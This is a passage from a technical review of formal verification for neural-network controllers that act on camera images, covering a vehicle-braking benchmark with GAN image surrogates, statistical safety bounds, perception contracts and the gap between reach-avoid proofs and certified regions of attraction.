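Of the 3,868 previously unresolved cells, 3,867 were safe and one was unsafe, so loose bounds rather than a dangerous policy had left them unresolved. These cells took about 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours. Backward analysis verified 3,774 of the grayscale cells and 4,216 of the colour ones, while symbolic analysis verified only three cells in total.

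In the colour version, the program has yet to analyse 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full colour benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. They also replaced the benchmark's original perception network, which uses *attention* (a type of layer that multiplies quantities computed from the image), with a convolutional one. In ten GPU-hours, the program verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The larger network was more accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 metres against 0.38.

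The colour surrogate has about 29,000 parameters and one latent, the sun's height above the horizon. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, it scored 0.82 on held-out images, against 0.49 for a colour GAN with 130 times as many parameters. The grayscale GAN scored 0.45 and reproduced the scene's average brightness but not its structure, so the complete result concerns a surrogate whose images look little like the camera's. The training images of both GANs are unpublished, and differences in scenery might explain some of the gap.

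The latents can also change at every step. In the colour version, the sun may jump from the horizon to overhead within a twentieth of a second. A safe verdict holds despite such jumps, but a cell may be falsified by a sequence of images that could never occur. The program computes its bounds in 32-bit arithmetic, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that the bounds account for all rounding errors.

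### Random samples found most of the crashes

Akinwande and colleagues report that uniform sampling found most of the failing trajectories. This is because many failures are unavoidable under the benchmark's equations. Full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so from 30 metres per second it needs about 57 metres to stop. About 32% of the initial states are too close to the obstacle for any policy to stop in time. Roughly 3,300 cells contain at least one such state, and these account for about 95% of the falsified grayscale cells.

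Gradients add little to a search for failures that fill a third of a two-dimensional set. The latents add many more coordinates, up to four for each of the 238 steps in the grayscale version, but random sampling still works because most crashes follow from the initial distance and speed alone. The pendulum is similar because the motor's limit determines most of the boundary of its ROA. It has only two state variables, so an engineer could replace Havens and colleagues' gradient search with dense random sampling and lose little except computing time. The argument for gradients depends on systems with many variables and on failures too rare to find by chance, and this benchmark tests neither.

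The grayscale result provides a complete list of the right answers, which few searches have. Every cell in which falsification found no crash was later verified as safe, so the search missed no failing cell. It used up to 5,000 uniform samples in each small cell, far more than would be practical over a large robot's states.

### Combining proofs with statistics

Ma and colleagues reduce the computation by verifying single initial states instead of cells. For each of 2,000 randomly drawn states, the verifier considers every latent of a GAN and tries to prove that the vehicle stays in its lane for $K$ steps. If it succeeds for a share $\hat a$ of $N$ states, then with confidence $1-\beta$ a new state drawn in the same way is safe with probability at least

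$$\hat a-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

They call the guarantee *semi-probabilistic* because it is statistical over initial states but covers the worst case over latents. It also depends on the assumption about $\epsilon$. For 2,000 states and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.03, so the bound cannot exceed 97% even if every proof succeeds. In that case, the formula with $(1-\varepsilon)^N$ from the discussion of random draws gives a better bound of 99.85%.

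The tests cover a taxiing aircraft and a car in simulation, and a one-tenth-scale car on a physical track. The images are grayscale and only 8 by 16 pixels. For the physical car, Ma and colleagues adapted the simulation's GAN using 400 hand-labelled images. Their training method gave a higher guaranteed probability than three other methods, but they show the results only in plots.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) replace the camera and perception network with a single function, so they don't need to generate images. The function returns a set of possible estimates of the car's position and heading in its lane. They make this set as large as safety allows, then prove that the car's tracking error never grows as long as every estimate lies in the set. They measured how often the real network's estimates do,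 and under some conditions it was over 90% of the time.

If 90% of estimates lay in the set and misses were independent, the chance that 20 successive estimates all lay in the set would be about 12%. The proof does not apply to a run that contains a miss, although a single miss does not necessarily cause a crash. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses similar sets, called perception contracts, and also checks them against data.

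### Reaching a goal is weaker than stability

The braking result is a *reach-avoid* proof. It shows that each trajectory enters a goal set (here, speed zero) within a fixed time and never touches an unsafe set on the way. Asymptotic stability is a different property, which requires that trajectories starting near an equilibrium stay near it and converge to it over unlimited time. The braking car has no single target state, since it may stop at any distance from the obstacle. Certificate functions such as Lyapunov functions also serve a different purpose. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), they typically verify only convergence and staying within a region.

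The same tools could still help certify an ROA. If the goal set is the set of states within the threshold $\delta$, a proof that all trajectories from a candidate set are in the goal set at step $T$ shows that the candidate set lies inside the finite-horizon ROA. Extending this result to the true ROA again requires a separate proof for the states within the threshold.

Without that separate proof, a finite-time result can hold for a closed loop that is not stable. In the cart-pole example of Geng and colleagues, the policy receives a single image, which shows the cart's position and the pole's angle but neither of their velocities. The equations of motion contain no friction, and velocity enters them only as a square, so any motion run backwards also obeys them. If trajectories converged to an upright pole at rest, their reversed versions would start arbitrarily close to that state and move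 away, which asymptotic stability forbids. Therefore, no policy of this kind can make the upright state asymptotically stable. The simulation's time steps do not add stability, because they slightly amplify small oscillations. The pole can still stay within 12 degrees for 20 steps, which is only 0.4 seconds.

### The nearest results to a certified ROA

No published proof appears to certify an ROA for a neural-network policy that acts on camera images. The closest in strength is Yang and colleagues' proof for a quadrotor with lidar, whose six distance readings have an exact formula. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* describes formal verification of the policy and its certificate as computationally challenging even for policies that receive the state directly.

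Other work gives up the neural network, the raw image or the proof:

- *From Pixels to Torques with Linear Feedback* maps raw images to motor commands with a linear policy. Because the policy is linear, the training can impose stability conditions from linear control theory. The policy balanced a real cart-pole, but such conditions do not give the size of a nonlinear system's ROA.
- Classical visual servoing steers a robot by the positions of a few features in the image. *Learning Stable Dynamical Systems for Visual Servoing* (2022) notes that its stability is ensured only close to the target, and only if the matrix that relates camera motion to feature motion is well approximated.
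- *A Fast Initialization Method for Neural Network Controllers* (2025) plots an ROA for a drone that uses a camera to intercept a target. The evidence is a relaxed Lyapunov condition, checked at sampled states of a simplified model.
- *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) estimates an ROA for a cart-pole through a learned two-dimensional description of the system, with a policy designed by linear-quadratic methods.

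Several results bound the effect of perception errors without proving convergence to an equilibrium. For linear machines, *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) derives a region around the training data in which the perception error stays bounded and which trajectories do not leave. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (2022) bounds the perception error in a region by

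$$L_p\,R+\max_i e_i,$$

where $e_i$ are the errors at the training points, $R$ is the largest distance from any state in the region to a training point, and $L_p$ limits how fast the error can change between them. The bound is rigorous if $L_p$ and $R$ are correct, but in practice they have to be estimated. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) bounds how far a policy's actions deviate, again with a stated probability, which does not settle where the machine ends up.

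The policy's input, as well as its size, is an obstacle to a proof for the image-based pendulum of Havens and colleagues. The 226,000 weights counted earlier for this policy are close to the total of about 220,000 parameters for the two networks in the colour braking benchmark. But the pendulum's policy receives 42,336 numbers at each step, compared with about 3,000 in the benchmark. It also uses two frames, so the verifier would need the previous angle as an extra variable.

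A stability proof for the surrogate would also weaken when applied to the real camera. The mismatch between their images acts like a disturbance that adds at most $\nu$ to a Lyapunov function $V$ in each step. If $V$ would otherwise fall by at least a share $\kappa$ per step, the bound after $t$ steps is

$$V(x(t))\le(1-\kappa)^t\,V(x(0))+\frac{\nu}{\kappa}.$$

The first term tends to zero, but the second remains. With $\kappa=0.01$ and $\nu=0.001$, the proof shows only that $V$ falls to 0.1. A real camera rounds every pixel to a whole number, so convergence to a small region around the equilibrium is a more realistic goal than convergence to the equilibrium itself.
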